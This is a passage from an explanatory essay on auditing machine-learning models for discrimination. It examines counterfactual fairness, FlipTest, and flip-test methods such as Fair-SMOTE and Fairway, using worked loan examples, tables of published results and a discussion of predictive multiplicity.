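The averages reported for these 44 women suggest a weaker conclusion. The bank accepted everyone in the test groups, including the women's causal counterfactuals. If it had refused any of the 44 women, counterfactual fairness would have flagged her, so all 44 must have received their loans. The method flagged them because the bank had refused about a third of the women similar to them. This may show that the bank's threshold hurts women with slightly weaker finances, but the original neighbour comparison would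 not have tested these 44 applicants, because the bank refused none of them.

#### Race and sex together

A non-white woman can claim two kinds of discrimination. In *multiple* discrimination, she suffers it both as a woman and as a non-white person, and can show each separately. In *intersectional* discrimination, she suffers it as a non-white woman, and the disadvantage may not show up when an analyst considers race or sex alone. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that European Union law recognises only multiple discrimination, a restriction that legal scholars have criticised. To test for multiple discrimination, Alvarez and Ruggieri ran their method once for race and once for sex and kept the applicants whom both runs flagged. To test for intersectional discrimination, they ran it once with "non-white woman" as the protected attribute.

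At k = 15, the separate runs agreed on only eight of roughly 1,830 non-white women, while the joint run flagged 130, including those eight. At k = 250, the numbers were 40 and 199. The refusal rates of the 122 women flagged only by the joint run at k = 15 help explain the difference.

| Test | Refused in control group | Refused in test group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex alone | 96% | 94% |
| Race alone | 93% | 23% |
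| Race and sex jointly | 93% | 1% |

The test for sex found almost no gap, so these women failed the requirement to show discrimination on both grounds. Alvarez and Ruggieri take this as support for treating intersectional discrimination as a separate category. The figures show that requiring two successful claims can exclude people with one strong claim. They are weaker evidence of a disadvantage specific to non-white women, because race alone produced a gap of 70 percentage points. Lawyers apparently advise such clients to base their claim on the dominant attribute.

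### What the causal graph assumes

Small changes to the equations can reverse a result. If being a woman lowered income by 6 instead of 8, J's counterfactual income would be 38, and the classifier would refuse her as a man too. If the graph had no arrow from sex to income, her income would stay at 32 and her savings would rise only to 22.

An analyst may not be able to tell from the loan file which version is right. Suppose sex has no effect on anyone's pay, but badly paid women apply for loans more often than badly paid men. The file will then show an income gap between the sexes, and an analyst who attributes the gap to sex will give every woman too high a counterfactual income. Alvarez and Ruggieri also assume that no hidden factor influences more than one of the attributes, and admit that this is difficult to test.

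Even with a correct graph, the calculation can give the wrong answer for an individual. In the loan simulation, the salary penalty varied from woman to woman. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's equations, U is a separate term added to the effect of sex, so the calculation adds the same estimated penalty back to every woman's salary. In their worked example, the salary rises from $35,000 to $50,796, an increase close to the average penalty. A woman who had lost only $6,000 would get the same increase.

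Alvarez and Ruggieri want domain experts and the people affected to agree on a graph before the test, though they do not expect anyone to find the one true graph. They leave the case where several graphs seem reasonable to future research. In a lawsuit, however, the two sides have reason to disagree, because the complainant benefits from a graph in which sex has a large effect on salary and the bank benefits from one in which it has none.

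They also concede that the test may sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the graph assumes that women earn less because of their sex, and the bank favours higher earners, the method is likely to flag some women near the threshold. It won't flag every woman. In the causal counterfactual for the woman in their worked example, her balance also rises, from $7,948 to $13,852, but her total under the bank's formula only goes from $74,740 to $120,056, still far below the $225,000 threshold. A flag is only initial evidence, and the bank can reply that it has to consider salary to lend responsibly.

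Some researchers try to avoid adjusting for everything by separating the paths through which race or sex affects a decision. They might adjust a woman's salary for discrimination by past employers, for example, but not for her choice of occupation. As a second article in Phenomenal World (2019) explains, these methods trace the effects of race through a causal diagram and keep only those that travel along paths judged fair. The analyst still has to know the diagram, and also has to decide which paths are fair, which is the kind of moral judgement that Kohler-Hausmann wants to make explicit.

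Kohler-Hausmann's deeper objection also applies to causal graphs. An arrow from race to postcode represents residential segregation as separate from race and caused by it. If segregation is part of what race *is*, the arrow is misleading, and the analyst has no separate cause to switch. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) similarly objects to treating race as skin colour alone, when it is socially constructed. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that Kohler-Hausmann later extended her argument to sex. They answer that a graph people have agreed on can still be useful for investigating discrimination, even if it isn't the truth about race or sex.

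### Pairing whole groups without a graph

Black and colleagues' tool, FlipTest, produces adjusted comparators without a causal graph. It matches the entire group of women to the entire group of men by optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another while minimizing a total, in this case the sum of the squared distances between matched people. Despite its name, FlipTest does not flip the protected attribute.

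Suppose three women have incomes of 30, 36 and 44, three men have incomes of 35, 42 and 50, and each woman must be matched with a different man. The total squared difference in income is smallest when 30 is paired with 35, 36 with 42 and 44 with 50, which gives 25 + 36 + 36 = 97. The woman with 36 is closest to the man with 35, but pairing them would leave the woman with 30 to be matched with 42 or 50, raising the total to at least 181. A classifier that approves loans for people with incomes of 39 or more rejects the woman with 36 and accepts her counterpart with 42, so FlipTest flags her. In each of the other two pairs, both people get the same decision.

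FlipTest pairs each woman with a man who earns somewhat more than she does, as a causal counterfactual might, but it bases the adjustment on the overall difference between the groups, whatever its cause. If the men in the data earned more only because they were older, FlipTest would still pair the women with better-paid men. Black and colleagues therefore do not claim to prove that sex caused a decision. They see this as an advantage, since the law on indirect discrimination does not require a causal link to the protected attribute.

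FlipTest sorts the flagged people into two "flipsets": women the model rejected while accepting their counterparts, and women it accepted while rejecting their counterparts. With an exact one-to-one matching, the two sets are the same size if and only if the model accepts men and women at equal rates. Even then, if both sets are large, the model may be treating some kinds of women unfairly.

Black and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated hiring model that considered work experience and hair length. Its developers had trained it to equalise hiring rates, and it hired 27 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Of 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected. The 715 rejected women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model had evened out the hiring rates by favouring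 long hair, which disadvantaged experienced women with short hair.

Exact matching is slow for large groups, and its results can change drastically with the sample. FlipTest therefore approximates it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one creates artificial records and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each woman's counterpart is then an artificial man who should resemble the real men in the data, so he is unlikely to be listed as a "wife". The approximation adds some noise. When Black and colleagues matched two samples of 10,000 from the same distribution, FlipTest flagged 315 people, or about 3 percent, where ideally it would have flagged none.

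They also compared FlipTest with causal counterfactuals from Kusner and colleagues' equations on the law-school data, using a model that predicted whether an applicant would finish the first year in the top half of the class. The causal counterfactuals changed the prediction for 811 Black applicants and FlipTest's counterparts changed it for 835, always in the applicant's favour. The totals were similar, but the methods did not flag exactly the same people, and those FlipTest flagged tended to have higher grades and test scores.

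Matching can go wrong when the groups are very different. In one test on Chicago police data, Black and colleagues matched 5,335 Black people at high risk of involvement in a shooting with only 629 white people, all quite young. FlipTest paired some older Black people with much younger white counterparts. The model relied heavily on age, so it rated the white counterparts as riskier, which made the older Black people seem to have benefited from their race.

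Like Clara's case, FlipTest raises the question of which differences between the groups a decision-maker may consider. In a simulated example from Black and colleagues, a model rates people's risk by their number of prior arrests, and one group has more arrests than the other. FlipTest matched people with different numbers of arrests and flagged 2,572 of the 10,000 people in the group with more arrests. When a rival tool, FairTest, compared people with similar numbers of arrests, the apparent discrimination shrank. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison makes sense if prior arrests are a strong indicator of reoffending.

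## Does a changed prediction show that the recorded decision was biased?

The single model's prediction for J, the refused applicant with an income of 32 and savings of 20, changes when her sex is flipped, so Chakraborty and colleagues would count her refusal as a biased label. Their Fair-SMOTE paper reports how many predictions change in each dataset and concludes, "That means we have found biased labels." Their Fairway paper first calls a disagreement between the two models only a possible sign of bias, but later describes the deleted records as having improper labels.

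The step from a changed prediction to a biased label relies on four premises.

1. The proxy classifier reproduces the decision-maker's behaviour.
2. Changing only the protected attribute is the right comparison.
3. If the prediction changes, the person's group decided their case.
4. If the person's group decided their case, the recorded label is biased.

Kohler-Hausmann and others dispute the second premise. The other three can fail even if it is true.

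### What the flag depends on

Let x stand for everything in a record except the person's sex and the recorded decision. Fair-SMOTE's model f predicts a decision from x and sex. For a woman, the test compares f(x, woman) with f(x, man). For a man it compares the same two predictions in the opposite order. It therefore flags a record exactly when

f(x, woman) ≠ f(x, man)

This condition does not use the person's own sex or the bank's decision. Neither does Fairway, which flags a record when the women's model and the men's model give different predictions for x. A person's sex and recorded decision affect the result only through training, where that person's record is one example among hundreds or thousands.

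The bank refused applicant C, a woman, and lent to applicant F, a man with the same finances, but each procedure must flag both applicants or neither. For their income and savings, the single model from the earlier example gives log-odds of +0.1 for a woman and +0.9 for a man. It predicts a loan in both cases, so the flip test flags neither applicant.

Fair-SSL can treat C and F differently, but only because it also checks the recorded decision. It ignores the person's own sex too.

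The range of flagged records in the earlier example follows from a general rule for logistic regressions. Let g(x) be the log-odds of a loan for a woman, and let b > 0 be the amount the model adds for a man. There are no interactions, meaning that b is the same for everyone. The model predicts a loan when the log-odds are at least 0. Since b is positive, the two predictions can differ only if the woman's version gets a refusal and the man's version gets a loan:

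g(x) < 0 and g(x) + b ≥ 0, which is the same as −b ≤ g(x) < 0

With b at 0.8, the test flags J, whose log-odds are −0.5, but not K, the other refused woman, whose log-odds are −1.2. Yet the flip raises their probabilities of a loan by similar amounts, 0.20 for J (from 0.38 to 0.57) and 0.17 for K (from 0.23 to 0.40). The test flags only J because she is closer to the decision boundary, so the flag is not evidence that the bank treated J worse than K.

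Moving the boundary can reverse the result. If the model predicted a loan at a probability of 30 percent or more, the boundary would be at log-odds of −0.85, and the flagged range would run from −1.65 to −0.85. The test would then flag K and not J, although the data and weights were the same.

### Four kinds of record

Even a perfect proxy would not make the flags accurate. Suppose the model's probabilities are exactly right, and the bank lends to 38 of every 100 women with J's log-odds and to 57 of every 100 men with the same finances. The model cannot predict each decision with certainty because the bank also considers things the file does not record. Suppose also that being a woman never helped anyone get a loan. Then about 20 of the 62 refused women would have got a loan as men, and the bank would have refused the others even if they had been men.

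The table repeats this calculation for five groups of 100 women, with each figure rounded separately.

| Log-odds as a woman | Loans per 100 women | Loans per 100 similar men | Women refused because of their sex | Share of the women's refusals | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 12 | 23 | 11 | 13% | no |
| −1.2 | 23 | 40 | 17 | 22% | no |
| −0.5 | 38 | 57 | 20 | 32% | yes |
| +0.5 | 62 | 79 | 16 | 43% | no |
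| +2.0 | 88 | 94 | 6 | 52% | no |

The 500 women fall into four cases.

| | Label biased | Label not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 350 |

The 80 false alarms consist of 38 women who got their loans and 42 whom the bank would also have refused had they been men. The 50 missed cases include women at both ends of the range. In this example, four of every five flags are wrong, and the test misses most of the biased labels.

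These totals depend on my having put equal numbers of women in each group, which a real bank's customers would not match.

The shares in the fifth column do not depend on group size, and they are higher for stronger applications. A refusal is most suspicious when the woman's finances were strong, but the flip test never flags such a woman, because the model predicts a loan for her whether she is listed as a woman or a man.

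A flag on a man is just as ambiguous. If the bank discriminated against women, a flagged man who got a loan may have benefited from his sex, but a flagged man the bank refused did not.

### When the label is not a decision

The fourth premise holds only if the label records somebody's judgement. In the Heart health dataset, the label records whether a patient has heart disease. Fair-SMOTE's test changes the patient's age group and flags 8 percent of the records. But heart disease is more common in older people, so an accurate model's prediction should sometimes change with the age group, even if the recorded diagnosis is correct.

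The same problem affects Adult, where flagging 11 percent of the records by sex amounts to calling about 5,400 recorded incomes biased. Employers may well have discriminated against some of the women in these records by underpaying them, but the records of their wages would still be accurate.

### How well the proxy imitates the decision-maker

The first premise is easier to check because the analyst can compare the proxy's predictions with the recorded decisions. In the Fair-SMOTE experiments, an ordinary logistic regression got 22 percent of the labels wrong on Default credit, 28 percent on Heart health and 12 percent on student grades. The flip test flagged only 6, 8 and 4 percent of the records in these datasets. On Adult, the model identified 42 percent of the people recorded as having high incomes. A proxy that makes many individual errors can still estimate the average effect of sex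 correctly, but the flip test relies on its predictions for individual records.

The proxy model also learns from the decisions being tested for bias. This helps when the bias is uniform. If a bank holds all women to a stricter standard, the model needs those biased decisions to learn the penalty. The test works much less well when the discrimination is uneven. Suppose one loan officer in 20 refuses every woman and the others ignore sex. A borderline woman's chance of a loan falls from 50 to 47.5 percent, which lowers her log-odds by 0.1. A flip test with a weight of about that size would flag a narrow band of people near the boundary, most of whom never dealt with the prejudiced officer. It would miss nearly all the women he refused.

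Missing information can produce the opposite error. Suppose loan officers ignore sex but consider how long applicants have held their jobs, which the file does not record, and women have held theirs for less time on average. The model will then give being female a negative weight and flag people near the decision boundary. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) states that a non-zero weight on a protected trait suggests that the trait influenced the decision only if the analyst has not omitted a relevant variable.

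#### Proxy attributes

Another column can account for the effect of sex, as "wife" did in the earlier example from Adult. Even if it accounts for only part of the effect, a flip test can miss the rest. Suppose a second column contains the same information as the sex column, and the two together must subtract 0.8 from a woman's log-odds. Many programs for logistic regression penalise the sum of the squared weights by default, and this penalty is smallest when each column subtracts 0.4. Changing only J's sex would then move her log-odds from −0.5 to −0.1, which is still a refusal, so the test would no longer flag her.

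A model trained without the sex column always passes the flip test, but its decisions may be no fairer. Chakraborty and colleagues removed the protected attribute from all five Fairway datasets and found almost no change in their bias measures. They checked the correlations between attributes, decided that these were not the cause, and concluded that the bias came mainly from improper labels.

A gap between men and women that remains after the sex column is removed shows that the other attributes carry information about sex, but not whether the recorded labels are biased. The two measures used, equal opportunity difference and average odds difference, compare people who have the same recorded label. If the other attributes carried no information about sex among such people, a model without the sex column would have the same error rates for men and women, apart from chance. Checking simple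 correlations can miss this information because, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) points out, proxy attributes may be related to the protected one in non-linear ways.

Training on flipped copies has a similar limitation. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) describes a model trained on each record together with a copy that changes the protected attribute, such as sex, but keeps the label. This breaks the link between sex and the label, but the model can still discriminate through an attribute such as job category, which is the same in both copies.

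### Equally accurate models can flag different people

Two proxies trained on the same data may be equally accurate but give different predictions for individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 people, two yes-or-no attributes and four linear classifiers. Each classifier classifies 75 people correctly, which is the best a linear classifier can do on this data. Yet any two classifiers give different predictions for 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which classifier the analyst picks.

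They use two measures of the problem:

- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the analyst replaced the chosen model with one competing model.
- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model.

On COMPAS, Marx and colleagues allowed competing models to be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the best linear classifier. The discrepancy was over 17 percent and the ambiguity was 44 percent. These are worst cases because the researchers searched for the models that disagreed most. Two models trained in the ordinary way would probably disagree less.

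When two models give different yes-or-no predictions for the same person, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For two proxies that are each wrong about 24 percent of German credit records, the limit is 48 percent. Fair-SMOTE flagged only 6 percent of the records, so two proxies could disagree far less than this limit allows and still produce different flags.

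Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much predictions vary when the training data change slightly. They drew random samples from the training records, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for the same people. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, it is

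1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A value of 1 means all the models agree, and about 0.5 means they split evenly. With 101 random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least about 18 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split almost evenly. Random forests may vary more than logistic regressions, but Cooper and colleagues also show a defendant for whom 100 logistic regressions split evenly.

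For some people, drawing a new training sample can change the prediction as easily as changing their race. A flip test on a single trained model cannot separate the two effects. Cooper and colleagues found that most of the benchmark datasets they studied were close to fair once they accounted for variation between training samples, even before they applied any method to improve fairness. This is a reason to doubt that biased labels explain every gap found in a single model.

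Methods for reducing bias are unstable in a similar way. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) compared methods that reached similar accuracy and fairness on five datasets, and looked at whose predictions each method changed. Fewer than 9 percent of the people affected by any of the methods were affected by all of them, though one unusual method is enough to lower this figure. A single method could also vary greatly between runs. Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier so that a second model cannot guess the protected attribute from its output. On COMPAS, it changed the predictions of 16.5 percent of people on average, but only 1.5 percent had their predictions changed in all ten runs.

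These were not flip tests, but they show why a stable total gives little assurance that the same people are counted each time. The Fair-SMOTE paper reports each share as the median of ten runs, and a median of 18 percent could come from the same people in every run or from largely different ones.

#### Small groups

The problem is worse for small groups. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) counted how many people in each group received a changed prediction as neural networks were trained. The smallest groups had the most changes.

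Even a single model fitted to both sexes is affected. Of the 1,000 customers in German credit, 31 percent are women and 70 percent have a good credit label, so a standard approximation puts the sampling error of the weight for sex at

1 / √(1,000 × 0.31 × 0.69 × 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.15

or more if sex is related to the other attributes. Even if the lender had ignored sex, an estimated weight of 0.15 or 0.2 in either direction would be unremarkable. A flip test would still flag everyone within that distance of the boundary. Unlike Luong and colleagues' neighbour comparison, these flip tests have no correction for chance.

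Training more models shows the variation but does not supply the missing data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the error estimates for German credit still varied widely after about a million models.

### Making the flags more reliable

An analyst can reduce some of these errors without new data. The first step is to use held-out predictions, for example by dividing the records into five parts and testing each part with a proxy trained on the other four. The proxy then cannot have memorised the decision it is assessing. This matters most for flexible models such as fully grown decision trees.

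The second is to require agreement among many proxies. The analyst trains 100 proxies on random samples of the records and flags J only if the prediction for her changes with her sex in at least 90 of them. This excludes people whose flags depend on the sample. Cooper and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary predictions by combining many models and withholding a prediction when the models disagree too much. They warn that models can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If the records omit how long people have held their jobs, all 100 proxies will share the resulting error.

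Forcing two models to agree does not solve this either. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested an algorithm by Roth and Tolbert that finds where two models disagree and updates them until their predictions are almost identical, without making either less accurate. A bank can then give each applicant one answer, but an auditor still can't tell whether that answer matches what the loan officer would have decided.

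The analyst can estimate how many flags arise by chance by shuffling the sex column at random, retraining the proxy and repeating the flip test. After shuffling, sex has no real connection with the decisions, so any flags are false alarms. If the test flags 6 percent of records before shuffling and 4 percent after, chance could explain most of the original flags.

Probability differences are more informative than a yes or no. They show the direction of the effect, and that J and K are in nearly the same position under the single model. Under Fairway's two models, for example, K's chance of a loan would be 73 percent as a woman and 23 percent as a man. But with a single logistic regression, the difference is largest for people halfway through the flagged range, at log-odds of −b/2, and shrinks on either side, so ranking people by it still mostly ranks them by their distance from the boundary.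 To find suspicious refusals, the analyst also has to consider the recorded decision, for example by looking for refused women whose predicted probability of a loan would be high if they were men.

Some newer methods examine the labels more directly. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) changes a limited number of training labels rather than the protected attribute. It uses a simpler model to estimate which labels matter most for a given person, changes them, retrains the network and checks whether that person's prediction changes. A changed prediction shows that the person's outcome depends on a few labels that might be biased, but not that those labels are biased. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looks for the training records that contributed most to a model's mistakes. The researchers tested this method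 on handwritten digits and chest X-rays after deliberately changing some of the labels.

### Checking against known bias

When researchers deliberately change labels, they know the right answers, which ordinary loan files don't record. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) changed the labels of some women and then tried to find them. It treated a woman as a likely victim if her predicted score was high when the model ignored the protected attribute but low when the model used it. Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, report that their method's corrections were right 86.7 percent of the time on synthetic data, compared with 71.9 percent for a baseline. On Adult, German credit and COMPAS, they could measure only whether the groups' rates became more equal, because nobody knows which of those labels are biased. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise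 correction on ML Fairness* (2023) gives the same warning about its results on real data.

The flip test would do poorly in such an experiment, for the reason proved above. Suppose an analyst takes women who got loans, randomly changes some of their labels to refusals, and retrains the proxy. The test does not use a woman's own label, so apart from any effect on training, it is no more likely to flag a woman whose label was changed than a woman with the same finances whose label was not. The flags might show that something is wrong in a region of the data, but the analyst could not use them to tell which records in that region were altered.

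The proxy's accuracy may not reveal the problem either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on favourable labels and its accuracy on unfavourable ones. For logistic regression on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, changing a fifth of these labels lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.76. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, balanced accuracy went from 0.67 to 0.68, a difference within the margin of error. Changing all of the labels lowered it to 0.73 on Adult and 0.55 on COMPAS.

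#### Students with two sets of labels

Lenders objects that randomly changed labels are too simple, because real prejudice depends on more than a person's group. Researchers may also build the same assumptions into the bias they add and the method they test. To avoid these problems, she and Calders created a dataset in which the bias came from people. It describes 856 secondary-school students, half of them girls, and records whether each passed an exam, which serves as the fair label.

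The biased label comes from volunteers who predicted how the students would do. Each volunteer saw eight profiles, which included a name that revealed the student's sex and details such as study time and alcohol consumption. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. The volunteers then ranked the eight students. In one version of the dataset, the two students ranked lowest are labelled "fail" and the two ranked highest "pass", while the others keep their real result.

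Of the students who had really passed, this procedure gave a "fail" to 105 of 346 boys (30 percent) and 54 of 361 girls (15 percent). If the volunteers had misjudged boys at the same rate as girls, about 52 boys would still have received a wrong "fail", so only about half of the boys' wrong labels can be attributed to their sex.

Much of that difference came through other attributes. Among students who drank heavily, 37 percent of girls and 34 percent of boys had a wrong "fail" label. But far more boys drank heavily, so judging heavy drinkers harshly affected boys more. A flip test that changed a student's sex and kept the drinking fixed would probably find little bias against boys here, even though many of the labels were wrong.

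Lenders used the dataset to test four methods of reducing bias, including Luong and colleagues' neighbour comparison but not a flip test. Each method started from the volunteers' labels, and the resulting classifier had to predict the real exam results. The neighbour comparison looked promising, especially with logistic regression, though its success depended on the classifier. Some methods did well when evaluated against the volunteers' labels but badly against the exam results. *ABCFair* (2024), which also used student data with both kinds of label, similarly found that methods with a better balance of accuracy and fairness on biased labels did worse on unbiased ones.

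The dataset is small, and an exam result is not quite the judgement that an unprejudiced volunteer would have made. Even an unprejudiced volunteer would have made mistakes, because a short profile is not enough to predict how a student will do in an exam. A method could therefore score lower for failing to correct a mistake that prejudice did not cause. Lenders also notes that the exam results are fair only in a limited sense, since some students may have had private lessons.

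## Deleting the flagged records before training

An analyst who can't tell which of the flagged labels are biased may decide not to train on any of them. Chakraborty and colleagues take this approach, called filtering, in Fairway and Fair-SMOTE.

1. Flag the discordant records in the training data, using one proxy classifier or one for each group.
2. Delete the flagged records.
3. Train the final model on the remaining records and evaluate it on separate, unfiltered test records.

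The proxies only select records. The final model makes all later predictions.

### What deletion changes

Whether a record is flagged depends on the person's other attributes, not on their sex or recorded decision. Filtering therefore removes both men and women, and both approvals and refusals, from the range where flipping sex changes the prediction.

In the earlier example of five groups of women, with 100 similar men added to each group, filtering deletes the 100 women with log-odds of −0.5 and the 100 men with the same finances. Of these, 38 women and 57 men got loans. Deleting them raises the overall loan rate from 44.6 to 46.3 percent for women and from 58.6 to 59.0 percent for men, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to just under 13.

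But the bank's penalty for women is still in the data. In each of the four remaining groups, women's log-odds are 0.8 below those of men with the same finances. A logistic regression trained on these groups would again estimate a weight of about 0.8, and would still refuse J and accept a male copy of her. Whenever a logistic regression describes the decisions correctly, deleting people according to the model's inputs makes the sample smaller but doesn't systematically change the weights.

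Filtering can work when the model is more flexible. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an income below 30, accepts everyone above 40, and accepts only men in between. A decision tree can learn this rule exactly, and the flip test then flags everyone between 30 and 40. After the analyst deletes their records, only refusals below 30 and loans above 40 remain, so income alone separates the two. A tree trained on these records will typically set a single boundary at 35, halfway across the gap. This removes the discrimination, but no remaining decision supports 35 rather than 32 or 38, because the analyst deleted every decision in that range.

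Real decisions rarely follow a logistic regression's formula exactly, so deleting the middle of the data usually changes the regression's weights too. Experiments are needed to find out whether the change makes the model fairer.

### Fairway

Chakraborty and colleagues combined filtering with parameter tuning. They used 70 percent of each dataset for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. After filtering the training records, they searched for logistic regression settings that did well on the validation records in recall, false alarm rate, average odds difference and equal opportunity difference. Recall is the share of people with a favourable label who get a favourable prediction, and the false alarm rate is the share of people with an unfavourable label who get one.

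To save time, the search tries a few settings, trains decision trees to predict how the untried ones would perform, and tests the most promising one next. The table gives medians from ten runs, before and after the full method, with the fairness measures shown as absolute values.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
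| Adult, sex | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.12 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.42 → 0.24 |
| Adult, race | 0.12 → 0.03 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.42 → 0.38 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.06 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.30 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| German credit, sex | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.04 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.99 → 0.96 |

Both fairness measures improved in the first three rows but got worse for COMPAS by race. Chakraborty and colleagues write that where Fairway reduces recall, it does so by only 10 to 12 percent. On Adult by sex, recall fell by 43 percent, as Fairway identified 24 of every 100 people with high incomes instead of 42.

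A loss of recall can itself narrow the gap between groups. About 24 percent of people in Adult have high incomes, so the figures in the first row imply that the model predicted a high income for about 7 percent of people, down from 14 percent. The fewer favourable predictions a model makes, the less room there is for a difference between men and women, and a model that makes none has no gap. The loss was also avoidable, because in the same experiments an older method called reweighing, which gives some records more influence in training instead of deleting any, produced the same two fairness scores on Adult by sex with a recall of 0.41.

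Chakraborty and colleagues also tried filtering without tuning, but they present the results in a chart and describe them only in general terms. Recall fell slightly in some cases and fairness improved significantly. Tuning without filtering did as well or better on recall and false alarms but worse on fairness.

As a further check, they flipped the protected attribute in the remaining records and found that far fewer predictions changed than before filtering. This is weak evidence that the model had improved, because they had deleted many of the records most likely to fail the check. In the example with five groups, none of the remaining records would fail, although the retrained model would still treat J differently as a man. Running the check on unfiltered test records would avoid this problem.

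### Fair-SMOTE

Fair-SMOTE balances the training data with synthetic records before filtering it. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on ten datasets with three kinds of classifier. They divided each dataset into five parts, used each part in turn as unaltered test data, and repeated the process ten times.

The table gives their results for logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. SMOTE is an older method that adds synthetic high-income records without regard to sex.

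| Training data | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SMOTE | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Fair-SMOTE nearly eliminated both gaps. It also raised recall and false alarms, but ordinary SMOTE raised them by almost the same amounts without deleting any records. The gain in recall is therefore probably due to balancing the data. High-income records make up half of the balanced data instead of a quarter, so a model trained on it predicts high incomes more often.

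At these rates, in a group of 1,000 people that includes 240 high earners, Fair-SMOTE's model would correctly identify about 170 high earners instead of 101, but would wrongly label about 190 people as high earners instead of 53. Its accuracy of 0.73 is lower than the 0.76 a model would get by predicting a low income for everybody.

Chakraborty and colleagues say that their method reduces bias "without compromising predictive performance". They base this mainly on recall and the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of favourable predictions that are correct. For logistic regression, recall and F1 each rose in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute and fell in four, while accuracy fell in all 12. On the German credit dataset, recall dropped from 0.94 to 0.62 and accuracy from 0.76 to 0.64, which is lower than the 0.70 accuracy of labelling every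 customer a good risk.

Some of the printed accuracies cannot be right. Accuracy must lie between recall and 1 minus the false alarm rate. For Fair-SMOTE on COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, that range is 0.62 to 0.68, but the paper reports an accuracy of 0.55. The figures for Adult and German credit don't have this problem.

Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how the model will be used. A charity looking for people to help may not mind them if it misses fewer people in need, but a lender would lose money on each one. The claim that deleting the flagged records does not reduce performance holds for some measures on some datasets, but not in general.

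The method reduced bias less when it handled sex and race together. On the Adult dataset, the statistical parity difference for sex fell to 0.09, compared with 0.03 when Fair-SMOTE balanced the data by sex alone.

The paper gives no results for balancing without filtering or for filtering without balancing, so its figures cannot show whether deleting records contributed to the improvement in fairness.

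### Testing deletion separately

Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues applied Fair-SMOTE's flip test to the original data and to data resampled by six methods. Across ten datasets and five classifiers, counting each protected attribute separately, they made 75 comparisons between a model trained on all the original records and one trained after filtering. In another 50 comparisons, they filtered for two protected attributes at once.

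The Scott-Knott statistical test determined the result of each comparison. A win in the table means that filtering did significantly better, and a tie means that the difference was not significant.

| Measure | One attribute: wins / ties / losses | Two attributes: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 36 / 36 / 3 | 29 / 20 / 1 |
| Statistical parity | 41 / 30 / 4 | 31 / 14 / 5 |
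| Average odds | 40 / 31 / 4 | 31 / 14 / 5 |
| Equal opportunity | 37 / 34 / 4 | 30 / 16 / 4 |
| Accuracy | 4 / 51 / 20 | 0 / 26 / 24 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2 / 38 / 35 | 0 / 20 / 30 |

Filtering on its own therefore tends to make models fairer. With one protected attribute, it significantly improved each fairness measure in about half of the comparisons and rarely made it worse. It also lowered balanced accuracy in nearly half. The table doesn't show the size of these changes, so an analyst can't use it to judge whether the gain in fairness is worth the loss of accuracy.

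Balanced accuracy may have fallen more often than accuracy because the filtered models missed more people with the rarer label. In Fairway's results on Adult by sex, for example, recall fell from 0.42 to 0.24, which lowered balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.62 despite fewer false alarms. Accuracy fell only from about 0.82 to 0.81, because high earners are a small part of the data.

#### Deletion after resampling

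Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues then ranked 14 techniques, which were the unmodified data and the six sampling methods, each with and without filtering. Adding the deletion step to Fair-SMOTE's own balancing method worsened its fairness rankings. With one protected attribute, it fell from 7th to 10th on disparate impact and from 5th to 8th on equal opportunity. With two, it fell from 9th to 11th on disparate impact and from 7th to 8th on equal opportunity. The differences behind these ranks may be small, but the results don't support Fair-SMOTE's deletion step. A likely reason is that balancing has already reduced the weight the proxy gives to sex.

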